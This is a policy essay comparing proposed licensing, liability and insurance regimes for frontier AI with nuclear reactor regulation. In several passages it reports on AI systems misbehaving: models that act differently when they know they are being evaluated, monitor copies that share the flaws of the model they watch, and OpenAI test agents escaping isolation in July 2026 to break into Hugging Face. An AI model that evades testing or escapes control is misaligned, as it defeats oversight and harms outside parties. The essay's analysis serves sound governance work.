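Engineers use failure records for a reactor's pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often it will melt down. Researchers cannot yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, so they rely on capability tests, which check whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a secure network. If it clearly cannot, the company needs fewer safeguards.

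Once a model has a dangerous capability, the company has to argue that the model won't use it or that something will stop it from doing so. Regulators in several industries ask for such an argument in the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kierans and colleagues think AI developers could adapt the safety cases that nuclear companies use, but concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a reactor accident.

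Ordinary testing cannot fill this gap. Suppose a company gives a model 3,000 tasks and never sees it attack an outside system. If the tasks are typical of the model's work, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks happen in fewer than one task in 1,000. But if customers give the model a million tasks a day, there could still be nearly 1,000 attacks a day. To be equally confident that there would be less than one a day, the company would need about three million tests without an attack.

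Unlike a reactor pump, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour.

Copies of a model also share its flaws, much as two generators can both fail if they draw on the same tank of contaminated fuel. A developer that uses one copy to monitor another may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

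Licensing is still possible without estimates of the odds of an accident. The AEC licensed reactors without them until 1975, relying on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection. An AI regulator could do the same by assuming that a capable model will try to escape, and asking what would stop it if the first barrier failed. Early reactor licensing may be a better guide for AI than the NRC's modern methods.

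### Evaluators by invitation

A company that runs a reactor cannot choose or dismiss the NRC inspectors stationed there, and the NRC can order a shutdown.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. There are agreed limits on what the six may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training.

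Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because the assessors do not get employee-level access. According to ITPro, each team sees what OpenAI thinks the team needs for its evaluation, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models.

These evaluators may understand the technology better than a new government agency would. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly describe the limits it worked under, so outsiders can judge how far to trust its findings. But the evaluators depend on OpenAI's agreement, and none has a regulator's legal power to stop a training run.

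OpenAI's assessors are closer to inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, than to those from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The institute got results partly because the NRC could act on its warnings. No equivalent agency can act on warnings from OpenAI's assessors.

### No safe distance

The NRC normally presumes that people within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor have a stake in the decision. But an AI model in a Texas data centre could help somebody attack a hospital in Kenya or design a virus that could spread worldwide. A regulator cannot reduce this danger by choosing a remote site, or use distance to decide who gets a hearing. It could instead pay an independent advocate to argue against each application, as many states do when a utility asks to raise its prices.

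The NRC's numerical goals would also give strange results for AI. They limit the yearly risk of prompt death for someone living near a reactor to about 5 in 10 million. An AI disaster that killed 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, once in 20,000 years would expose everyone to the same risk, but few people would call that acceptable. Limiting each person's risk works tolerably well when an accident can reach only one region, but an AI regulator would also need to limit the size of a possible disaster.

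Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a disaster could reach everyone, about 96% of the people at risk could not vote for the government that issued an American licence. Graham raised the opposite problem in 2023, when he said that rules that ignored China would never quite work. A reactor in China poses little danger to Ohio, but a Chinese AI model might endanger people there, and an American licence would not control it. Countries would need to agree on common conditions, which is much harder than passing a domestic law.

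### Incumbents, weak regulators and rapid change

A licence can protect the companies that already have one from competition, because large developers can afford compliance departments that start-ups cannot. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing is therefore not reassuring in itself. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations.

Illinois exempts companies below a revenue threshold from its strictest duties. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded newcomer could train a very capable model before it had sold anything. A threshold based on computing power or tested abilities would cover that company, and would probably keep out few competitors, since anyone who can pay for a training run on that scale can also pay for a safety review.

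The regulator might also be weak. The NRC has made serious mistakes despite decades of experience. A new AI agency would know less and would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise can end up serving the industry, and suggested making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. The President could probably also dismiss the agency's leaders.

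A weak regulator could be worse than none if its approval persuaded people to trust a dangerous model. Without a regulator, though, only the developer judges whether a model is safe, and it is no more independent than a weak regulator. The NRC improved its inspections after Three Mile Island because it already had the legal powers and the staff. Congress would lose time if it waited for a disaster before creating an AI regulator.

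The pace of AI development is the hardest objection to answer. The NRC's technical review of TerraPower's reactor took 18 months, which was fast by its standards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. At that rate, OpenAI would replace its best model about seven times during an 18-month review.

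The NRC lets reactor operators make many changes without its approval, provided they raise the risk by no more than a minimal amount. An AI regulator could likewise approve a company's security, testing methods and rules for stopping a run, and fully review only models that crossed a new threshold of ability. This would reduce the delay. But a reactor operator can usually predict what a new valve will do, whereas an AI developer may not know that a small update has made its model much better at hacking until somebody tests it.

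### Who has to prove what?

Most of the leading proposals in Congress would let officials stop a dangerous model but would not require the company to get approval first. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would cover models that nobody outside the company had used. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws.

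Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require more of the government before it could stop a model. According to Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

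When nobody is sure whether there is a danger, these emergency powers let a company carry on until officials have found one, whereas a licensing regime makes it wait until it has satisfied the regulator. The NRC had the stronger power of a licensor over Davis-Besse, yet its staff seemed to want proof before they would close the plant. Anthropic's draft would legally require officials to produce strong evidence. It would also protect developers from a president who wanted to punish a company for political reasons, a reasonable worry if the President controls the regulator.

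Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. A full licensing system is therefore unlikely while he is president.

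### What would a licence have changed in July 2026?

If Congress did create a licence, it could more easily borrow reactor licensing's methods for controlling a company than its methods for measuring danger. The law could require permission before the dangerous work begins, provide for inspectors whom the company does not choose, and let the regulator stop work when the company breaks a condition. The NRC's risk targets and siting rules would be of little use, and a 40-year term would be far too long for a product that its maker may replace within months.

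If OpenAI had needed a permit for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, it would have had to explain how it would isolate the agents. Inspectors could have looked for a way out before the test began, and might have found one. But OpenAI presumably believed its agents were isolated, and a hurried inspector might have accepted its assurances, as the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's at Davis-Besse.

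The licence would more certainly have made a difference afterwards, because the regulator could have suspended OpenAI's permit for similar tests until the company showed that it had fixed the problem. Without a licence, OpenAI decided for itself which work to pause and when to resume it.

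## Would a reactor-style liability scheme suit frontier AI?

Congress could make frontier AI developers buy insurance and share the cost of a disaster, as reactor operators do. Such a scheme could pay for a cyberattack that caused several billion dollars of damage, but not for an engineered pandemic. Because there are so few developers, each would have to promise billions of dollars to match the reactors' fund. Insurers would also have to price a danger with almost no history of claims.

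### What developers can insure now

Reactor operators must carry $500 million of liability insurance per site. OpenAI had up to about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover to other companies, but for no more than $25 million to $50 million each.

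Many ordinary business insurance policies probably cover some AI accidents, because insurers wrote them before they thought of excluding AI. This coverage may not last, since by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

Developers also use contracts to pass losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business at the fees the business paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that paid $60,000 a year and lost $5 million because of the model's errors could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Outsiders haven't signed such a contract, but they also have no agreed way to claim for their losses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked for a full log of what they had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences. CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed.

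### Copying Price-Anderson

In 2024, Trout proposed the scheme that most closely copies the one for reactors. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so nobody else would be liable to them. Liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would only lead developers to develop less, not to take more care.

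He also argues that the company that gets furthest ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A yearly premium would make that company pay now for a disaster it does not expect.

Price-Anderson directs claims to the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. An AI developer resembles the designer, but Trout would direct claims to the developer because customers can do little to prevent accidents with a highly autonomous model that they don't understand. This makes sense when the developer runs the model on its own computers. It makes less sense if a hospital connects the model to its drug pumps without testing it, because exclusive liability would protect the hospital from its patients' claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer could normally still try to recover money from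 the hospital.

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The pool would pay for smaller, recurring losses, unlike the reactor operators' pool, which pays only for large accidents. The federal layer would pay for rare disasters.

The paper proposes this scheme as an alternative to licensing, which it describes as too rigid. But reactor operators have always needed a licence as well as insurance. An AI scheme that didn't require a licence would have to rely on insurers to do the regulator's job.

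Renee Henson proposes a broader scheme in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Her examples include self-driving cars and tools that hospitals use to manage risk. The case for government money is weaker for these uses than for frontier models, because car crashes and medical mistakes are common enough for private insurers to learn what they cost.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal layer of coverage but wait before starting it. The government would first collect data on AI accidents and find out which losses private insurers refuse to cover. Once the federal layer started, insurers and developers would pay for losses before taxpayers did. CSIS prefers this to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, because there is some evidence that the Act made people less careful.

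Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues describe the federal government as covering losses beyond the reactor operators' pool. It no longer does this for large reactors, so an AI scheme with a federal top layer would resemble the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Victims would fare better than under today's Act, but taxpayers would pay more if a disaster happened.

### Making competitors pay

Developers could also guarantee one another's debts without federal money. In most American states, when an insurance company fails, the other insurers help pay its customers' claims. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would apply the same idea to AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest.

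Under Price-Anderson, a reactor owner pays at most $165.9 million per reactor after its own accident. Friedman's simplest version would make the responsible developer pay until it had nothing left, so having other developers share the remaining damages would do little to make it careless. But he worries that bankruptcy could send a developer's staff and technology to less scrupulous companies, so he also considers making the other developers pay sooner, perhaps as a loan that the responsible developer would have to repay.

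Each developer would pay in proportion to the risk it posed. If victims were still owed $10 billion and one company accounted for 40% of the other developers' measured risk, it would pay $4 billion. This improves on the reactor scheme, which charges careful and careless operators the same amount per reactor. But Friedman suggests estimating risk from a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure the scale of a company's work, so better security would not reduce its bill unless the formula counted security too.

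### Strict liability without a cap

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, published a rival plan in July 2026. Its model bill, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make a developer strictly liable for any catastrophe its AI model caused. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over 12 months. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

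The summary mentions no cap, compulsory insurance or shared fund. Victims of a $200 billion disaster would have a legal claim to the full amount, but a developer with $20 billion could pay them only about ten cents for each dollar they lost, which is the judgment-proof problem again. The institute's bill would give developers more reason to be careful than a low cap would, while a compulsory fund would make payment more certain. Congress could get both benefits by requiring insurance and a pool without limiting what the responsible developer owed beyond that.

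| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays next | Federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | The developer's insurer | The developer, up to a cap | For losses nobody can insure |
| *Reinsuring AI* | Private insurers | An industry pool, for recurring losses | For rare disasters |
| CSIS | Insurers and developers | The whole industry | Above the industry's share, once Congress activates it |
| Friedman | The responsible developer | The other developers | None |
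| Future of Life Institute | The responsible developer | Other developers that helped create the model | None |

### The Illinois bill OpenAI supported

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced a bill that would have protected developers without giving victims anything in return. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3444, covered "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human involvement and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

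A developer would not have been liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it had to publish a safety plan, follow the plan before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. It could skip these steps for a new model that it did not reasonably expect to be materially different from one it had already evaluated.

| | Price-Anderson, for a large reactor | Illinois SB 3444 |
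|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $500 million per site | None required |
| Shared fund | Up to $15.8 billion from reactor owners | None |
| Permission in advance | An NRC licence | None, only published documents |
| Payment to victims | Up to $16.3 billion | Nothing from a developer that qualified for protection |

Carelessness is usually less serious than recklessness, which means ignoring a known danger. Suppose a developer carelessly let an AI agent escape from a test, and the agent shut down a power network, causing $2 billion of damage. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the victims could have recovered nothing from the developer, though they could still have sued somebody else, such as the power company.

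Under the bill, a developer's liability could also have fallen once damage reached the threshold. A careless developer whose agent caused $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it under ordinary law, but could have owed nothing if the agent had caused $1 billion of damage. Under Price-Anderson, the industry's liability stops growing once damage reaches the cap, but it does not fall to zero.

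In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards consistent safety rules across the states but did not defend the liability protection. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was exaggerated, because reckless developers would still have been liable, but victims would have found recklessness much harder to prove than carelessness.

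The state senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, after three extensions of the committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). The full senate had not voted on it. In July Governor Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Legislators could still revive SB 3444 before their term ends in January 2027.

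### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

The reactor fund is large because the owners of 95 reactors contribute to it. If five AI developers each promised $158 million, the amount now due for one large reactor, they would raise only $790 million. To match the reactor fund's $15 billion, they would have to promise $3 billion each. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each.

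A $3 billion liability for each AI developer would be comparable to sums that companies already face. A nuclear company with 20 reactors would owe up to $3.16 billion after an accident at any American plant, and Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. Reactor owners can spread their payments over about seven years. On the same terms, each AI developer would pay up to about $470 million a year, but victims would have to wait for some of the money.

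Developers might be unable to pay just when victims needed the money. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could crash the stock market and make borrowing harder. Customers might abandon every developer's models at once, and governments might order similar models shut down. A utility that sells electricity to households has a steadier income than a developer that depends on investors.

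Developers could reduce this danger by paying in advance. If five of them each set aside $300 million a year, they would have $15 billion after ten years, before any interest. But ten years is a long time in AI, and the fund would hold only $1.5 billion after the first year. Equal payments would also be much harder for a new company than for Google, which is a good reason to base each developer's payment on risk instead.

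Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds. They pay at the start, so the cash is available even if the developer is bankrupt. They earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The bonds are expensive, however, and supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that there is also no agreed measure of an AI disaster that could trigger payment. For instance, a bond that paid only when a model was offline for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave dangerous advice.

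Even a fund as large as the reactors' would cover very different shares of the costs of different disasters. The cost of Hurricane Katrina comes from Friedman, and the other two costs come from Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

| Past disaster | Estimated cost | Share a $15 billion fund would cover |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | All of it |
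| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $125 billion | 12% |
| Covid-19 pandemic | $16 trillion in the United States | 0.1% |

AI caused none of these disasters, but a model could help somebody cause one on a similar scale. The fund would work well for a disaster like NotPetya, but after one like the pandemic, a family that had lost $100,000 would receive less than $100.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. If an insurer had 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, it could expect to pay about $10 million a year. If their accidents were unrelated, it would very rarely pay more than twice that. But if the customers all used the same AI model, and a flaw in it cost each of them $1 million once in a hundred years, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years and $1 billion in the other, though its average cost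 would still be $10 million a year.

Three companies' models account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that covers a law firm, a hospital and a bank may therefore think it has three small risks when it has one large one. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon insurance broker quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that produces "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

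This is a bigger problem for companies that insure AI users than for a pool of developers. If one developer's model fails, the others may be unharmed and able to contribute, just as most reactors keep running after an accident at one of them. But the pool would be weakest if several models failed together, which could happen because developers use similar training methods and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on others.

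### Who caused the damage?

Scientists can usually trace radioactive dust to the plant it came from, but with AI, people might disagree about whose system caused the damage, or whether it could have happened without AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot, two textbooks and a friend's advice to make a weapon, the chatbot's developer would argue that the terrorist would have succeeded without it. Strict liability does not settle this argument, because victims still have to prove what caused their losses.

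Assigning liability is harder still when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then change the model and run it privately. The Future of Life Institute would hold the original developer responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. If a second frontier developer had modified the model, victims could recover full damages from either company, and the two companies would divide the cost between themselves. This would spare victims a technical dispute. Because a developer cannot recall published weights if somebody misuses them, it would also make publishing powerful weights very risky, which the institute would probably consider an advantage.

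A federal fund would also need a clear rule for when it had to pay. After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers for the drug company Merck disputed about $1.4 billion of coverage, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. The choice of official matters, since the NRC declined to declare even Three Mile Island an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

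### Prices without claims

Insurers normally base prices on past claims, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Claims would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks eight times as long after a year, so last year's claims would involve much less capable systems.

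Trout replies that every new risk starts without a history of claims, and that insurers can test an AI model cheaply, whereas they could not stage a reactor accident. He adds that in the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The comparison may be unfair to the government, because its 1975 study gave that figure for core melts, a narrower category than serious incidents. His point about testing is stronger, but tests reveal more about whether a model can do harm than about how often it will.

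Insurers can still charge for their uncertainty. In the 2025 article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Nuclear insurers charge about 0.3%. At 6% to 10%, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Ignoring overheads, an insurer charging 10% breaks even if it has to pay the full amount once every ten years.

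Trout also looked at how insurers had priced other rare disasters. They did fairly well when they knew they were covering a danger, even if they were unsure how likely it was, but badly when they had not thought of it, as with terrorism before September 2001. This supports making insurers state whether their policies cover AI, even before anyone has good data.

### Would insurers make developers more careful?

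Trout concludes that insurers could reduce the danger from frontier AI, but probably won't unless the government steps in. He compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory. Under the worse one, many AI companies would have to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims data before adjusting their prices. Large developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it.

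The better law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, and they could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of this cover. He therefore proposes encouraging developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they would own together, and threatening to force private insurers into a joint pool if the developers don't.

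A mutual's members would benefit from each other's safety research and have a reason to inspect each other, as nuclear companies do. Trout finds that pollution insurance has sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent spills but seems to have reduced catastrophic ones. This is some evidence for his choice to concentrate on disasters, although a leaking tank is easier to inspect than an AI model.

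Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. According to CSIS, research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed mainly on price and coverage, and often failed to enforce their security requirements. They may even have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout accepts part of this criticism. He says some insurers' lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could have become evidence of carelessness. Strict liability would help, since a company that has to pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding its mistakes.

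The members of an AI mutual would compete fiercely, so they might hesitate to show each other their models, and they might all prefer standards that did not slow them down. The mutual would also have no financial reason to prevent losses above its $2 billion limit, just as a reactor insurer has none above $500 million.

Compulsory insurance can also work like a licence, because a developer that nobody will insure has to stop. If the insurer is a mutual, the developer's competitors make that decision and might be tempted to keep a newcomer out. Trout says American competition law would still forbid members to exclude a company arbitrarily. Even so, it is better to give this power to a public regulator that voters can remove, at least indirectly.

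### When nobody is left to claim

Some experts fear that AI could cause human extinction. No liability scheme could compensate anyone for that, and the threat of a lawsuit would give developers no extra reason to avoid it, because no court would exist to hear the case. Liability might be almost as ineffective for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, because the companies, their insurers and perhaps the government could all be unable to pay.

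One answer is to let courts award extra damages against a developer when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this argument, which Trout and colleagues summarise. For example, if an escaped AI agent did $2 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion. The developer would then pay for the danger it had created without waiting for a catastrophe, which might leave no one alive to compensate.

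However, a judge would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. If the true chance were one in a million, the right sum would be $1 million. Large and unpredictable awards would also be hard to insure, so some scholars want to limit them. Weil's approach would be most useful for accidents that clearly share a cause with a possible disaster, such as an agent escaping its developer's control.

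### What should the public get in return?

The public already carries the risk that nobody insures. Even if Congress promised nothing, it would face great pressure to help after a disaster, and developers may be relying on that. A formal promise would make help more certain for victims, but it could also make developers less careful. Developers should pay for the promise from the first day, because it would immediately make investors and customers feel safer. CSIS argues that a federal layer would cost nothing if a disaster never happened, but developers would still have benefited from it.

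A fair fee depends on odds that nobody knows. Suppose the government agreed to cover damage between $15 billion and $100 billion, and that a disaster would use up the whole $85 billion. If the annual chance of a disaster were one in 1,000, the government should collect $85 million a year, or $17 million from each of five developers. At one in 10,000, each would pay $1.7 million a year. Either fee would be a small cost for the largest developers. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has made a modest profit for the government, but this doesn't show that its fees were high enough, because an insurer can charge too little and still profit until its first large claim.

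A flat fee alone would be a poor bargain because it gives a developer no reason to improve its security. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also demand better security and more openness in return for its promise. These conditions would give taxpayers some of the control that a private insurer expects when it covers a dangerous business. The government could also share summaries of its classified tests of dangerous abilities with insurers, who have no other way to get them.

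The government should also be able to refuse cover for a particular model. If the law required cover before a large training run, a refusal would prevent the run. This power is more valuable than a fee when the possible harm is death on a scale that no payment could compensate for. But cover would then amount to a licence, and the government would face all the difficulties of judging an AI model's safety in advance. Any insurance scheme that covers catastrophes has these difficulties, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable.

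Taxpayers could also fairly ask why they should support the industry at all. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that governments should use public money to cover private companies' technological risks when the benefits are less clearly public than those of vaccines or renewable energy. AI developers could answer that better medicines and cheaper services benefit everyone. If so, they should find it easier to persuade voters to accept the risk openly, with the price and conditions written into law.

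Many of the victims might live in other countries. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot from an American developer's published model. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, patients might be able to sue the local company, but it is unclear whether they could sue the American developer. A fund for American victims alone would pay these patients nothing, even though the developer had put them at risk too.
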